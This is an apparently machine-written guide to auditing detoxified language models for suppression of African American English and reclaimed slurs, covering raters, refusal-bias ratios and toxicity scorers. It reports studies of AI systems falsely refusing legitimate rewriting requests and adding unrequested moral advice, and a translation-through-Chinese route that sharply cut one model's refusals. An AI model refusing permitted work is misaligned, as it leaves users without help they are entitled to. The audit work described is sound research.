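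The auditor should count terms in all of the output, not only in the flagged part, where the DeepMind researchers counted "gay".

The same researchers noticed that the standard test stops every output after 20 tokens, which can cut a word in half. A longer word cut down to "ass" may then trigger a toxicity classifier or inflate a count of AAE pronouns. They recommend longer samples that end with a complete sentence.

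Word counts work for identity terms, but detecting AAE requires a tool that recognises grammar, like the one Deas and colleagues used. A dialect classifier trained on tweets is not enough on its own. AAE speakers should check a sample of any tool's results.

More mentions of identity terms aren't always better, so people have to read the output as well as count the terms. Demir and colleagues' model made unrequested comments on race and gender, which would have raised the count.

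### Judgements by speakers and group members

General quality ratings are too coarse to detect collateral suppression. The DeepMind researchers asked people whether the output was comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt. The detoxified models scored within 4 percentage points of the original on each question, although the same kind of filtering had widened the loss gaps between groups.

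An auditor should recruit readers who speak African American English (AAE) or belong to the group in question, and ask them whether each text sounds like something a speaker would write, whether it stays on the subject, and whether it demeans anyone. The readers shouldn't know which model wrote which text, but they should know that some texts are in AAE, since Sap and colleagues found that telling readers about a text's dialect changes how offensive they rate it.

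A detoxified model rarely produces toxic text, so a random sample contains little of it. The DeepMind team showed raters extra texts with high Perspective scores and gave those texts less weight in the averages. The same approach would work for texts that mention a group or contain AAE. The team also let raters opt out or split their time between this and other tasks, which matters more when the abuse is aimed at the raters' own group.

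Readers from the same community will also disagree with each other, so the auditor should publish the spread of their answers as well as the majority view. Even five readers per text is expensive, so this test can't cover as many texts as the automatic tests can. It works best on texts where the earlier tests gave conflicting results or suggested a problem.

### Testing refusals

A chatbot can also suppress harmless language by refusing to process it. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine language models to remove the toxicity from posts while keeping their meaning. The posts came from three English datasets totaling about 47,000 texts. The request is legitimate even if the post is hateful, so they counted every refusal as false. They also counted answers that added unnecessary moral advice. Refusal rates ranged from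 about 3 to 32 percent, depending on the model and dataset.

For each kind of target, Im and colleagues calculated a bias ratio:

bias ratio = target's share of the refused texts / target's share of all texts

If texts about nationality made up 10 percent of the data and 16.3 percent of the refusals, the ratio would be 1.63, meaning the models refused those texts 1.63 times as often as the average text. Proebsting and colleagues' measure has the same form but uses false flags instead of refusals.

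| Target of the text | Average bias ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Disability and ability | 0.99 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

The ratios for race and sexual orientation were between 1.16 and 1.30. The target group may not be the cause of these differences, because the refused texts also had higher toxicity scores than the average text in nearly every comparison. If the posts about nationality were more toxic than those about gender, a model that reacted only to toxicity would produce the same ratios. Im and colleagues analyse toxicity and target group separately, so their results can't rule this out.

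Putting different groups into the same sentence avoids the problem. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, compares seven moderation systems this way. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, each test sentence combined "all" or "some", the name of a group and a hateful phrase, and some sentences also called for hostility or harm. An auditor could ask a chatbot to rewrite such sentences, then check whether its refusals of the same insult vary with the group named.

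Im and colleagues used another language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, to identify refusals. It agreed with two human annotators 83.5 percent of the time or slightly more, while the annotators agreed with each other 94.5 percent of the time. That may be good enough for an overall refusal rate, but an auditor comparing groups also has to check whether the judging model makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. Phi-4 also labelled the target groups, so mistakes in those labels would affect the ratios too.

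An audit for collateral suppression needs requests involving harmless text as well as requests to rewrite hate speech. The harmless text could be a story about two women planning their wedding, or a text message in AAE that the user wants shortened but not translated. Each request should have a counterpart about a majority group or in mainstream English. The auditor should count it as a failure if the model shortens the AAE message but turns it into mainstream English, which a count of refusals would miss.

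The auditor should also include prompts that differ only in how the user describes themselves, and check whether the answers are equally correct. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) found that answer quality varied with details about the user, even for objective questions where those details were irrelevant.

Testing the product that people use is also worthwhile. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots' web interfaces consistently moderated more strictly, so testing only the programming interface could miss refusals that ordinary users encounter.

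An audit should include some requests that the model ought to refuse, because a low refusal rate can mean that the model is failing to recognise hateful text. Im and colleagues reduced GPT-4o mini's refusals from 11.8 to 1.1 percent on one dataset by translating the posts into Chinese, having the model rewrite them, and translating the results back. They suspect that models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at recognising hateful Chinese text.

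### Choosing a scorer for the outputs

Auditors often want a toxicity score for the model's output, to check that detoxification worked. The score needs to come from a different scorer than the one that supplied the penalty, or the model will get credit for avoiding harmless words that the scorer rates as too toxic. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues trace this circularity through a decade of research in which researchers used Perspective to filter training data, supply labels and then evaluate the resulting models.

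An independent scorer needs to be trained on different labels, not just built with a different architecture. The DeepMind researchers filtered their model's output with a separate classifier so that they could use Perspective only for grading. But they had trained that classifier on Jigsaw's Civil Comments, so the two may share errors. Detoxify has the same problem.

Using several scorers helps to expose such errors, because when scorers disagree, at least one must be wrong. Fasching and Lelkes found that their seven systems rated the same content differently, and the differences were larger for groups defined by education, interests or class than for those defined by race, gender or sexual orientation. Comparing scorers won't reveal a mistake that all of them make.

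For example, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) studied reclaimed slurs by testing four moderation models and four general language models, with Perspective for comparison, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with the majority of these annotators, measured by Cohen's κ, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below 0. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

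The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems because the annotators were told to assume the author belonged to the group, while the simplest prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. WildGuard was also built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Still, agreement among these systems would give an auditor little protection against errors on language that Black speakers have reclaimed.

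Accuracy would have hidden much of this. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have scored 59 percent. Only two of the systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

Perspective is no longer a practical choice for a new audit. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access from new users and requests for higher quotas after February 2026, and it offers no help with moving to another tool. Perspective will shut down at the end of the year, and after that nobody will be able to repeat a published test by rescoring a model's output with it.

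Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Auditors can use the archive to compare a new scorer with Perspective on old texts, but it has no scores for text from newly trained models. Teams that still have access to Perspective should save their models' outputs with the scores, the date and any threshold they used. The date matters because Perspective's retraining changed the ranking of 37 language models on one benchmark.

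Switching to another company's service could recreate the problem. OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always refers to the latest version, so the same query may give a different result next year. A model with downloadable weights is safer because the auditor can keep the exact version. If the model's definition of toxicity comes from a prompt, the auditor has to keep the prompt too.

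### Should a model write AAE and reclaimed slurs?

An audit can show that a model has stopped writing AAE, but people disagree about whether that is a fault. The DeepMind researchers argue that a language model has no identity, so it isn't safe for one to write reclaimed slurs that members of a group can use safely among themselves. They accept that this rule would be wrong for some applications. Writing dialogue for a novel may be one.

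Their argument is reasonable for slurs, whose meaning depends on who is speaking. It doesn't extend to most of AAE, because a sentence like "She at the library" insults nobody, whoever writes it. People object to a chatbot that speaks AAE for other reasons, mainly that it may look like imitation or appropriation. Mire and colleagues take this risk seriously, and cite the study in which AAE speakers trusted a chatbot less when it used their dialect.

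A model that understands AAE but doesn't write it couldn't help speakers write in their own dialect, and it may not be a safe compromise either. Mire and colleagues point out that better understanding could make it easier to monitor Black speakers online.

An audit should report separately how well a model understands AAE, how well it writes AAE on request, and how often it uses AAE unprompted. Much of the disagreement is about unprompted use. It is much harder to defend a model that misunderstands a question in AAE or can't write the dialect when a speaker asks for it. With separate results, a developer who wants the chatbot to answer in mainstream English by default can accept a fall in unprompted AAE and still treat a fall in the other two as damage. Slurs on request remain a difficult case because the model can't verify who is asking.

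At present, developers mostly make these decisions themselves. Mire and colleagues want AAE speakers to have decision-making power over how systems use their dialect, and Hartmann and colleagues want affected communities to help define toxicity through an open, documented process. Neither proposal assumes that a community has a single opinion. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the source of the 300 posts with slurs, preserves every annotator's answer because communities have what its subtitle calls "heterogeneous attitudes", and a majority vote would hide a three-to-two split.

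Even a rule that everyone accepted might be hard to apply. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models repeated the definitions' vocabulary in their explanations, but some of them made worse decisions. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most after they told it that reclaimed language was not a violation, largely because it became more lenient towards every post. That included derogatory posts, which increases the risk of missing abuse.

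Whoever sets the rule should set it before the audit begins. Otherwise, a developer whose model has lost its ability to write African American English (AAE) can say afterwards that the model was never supposed to write it.
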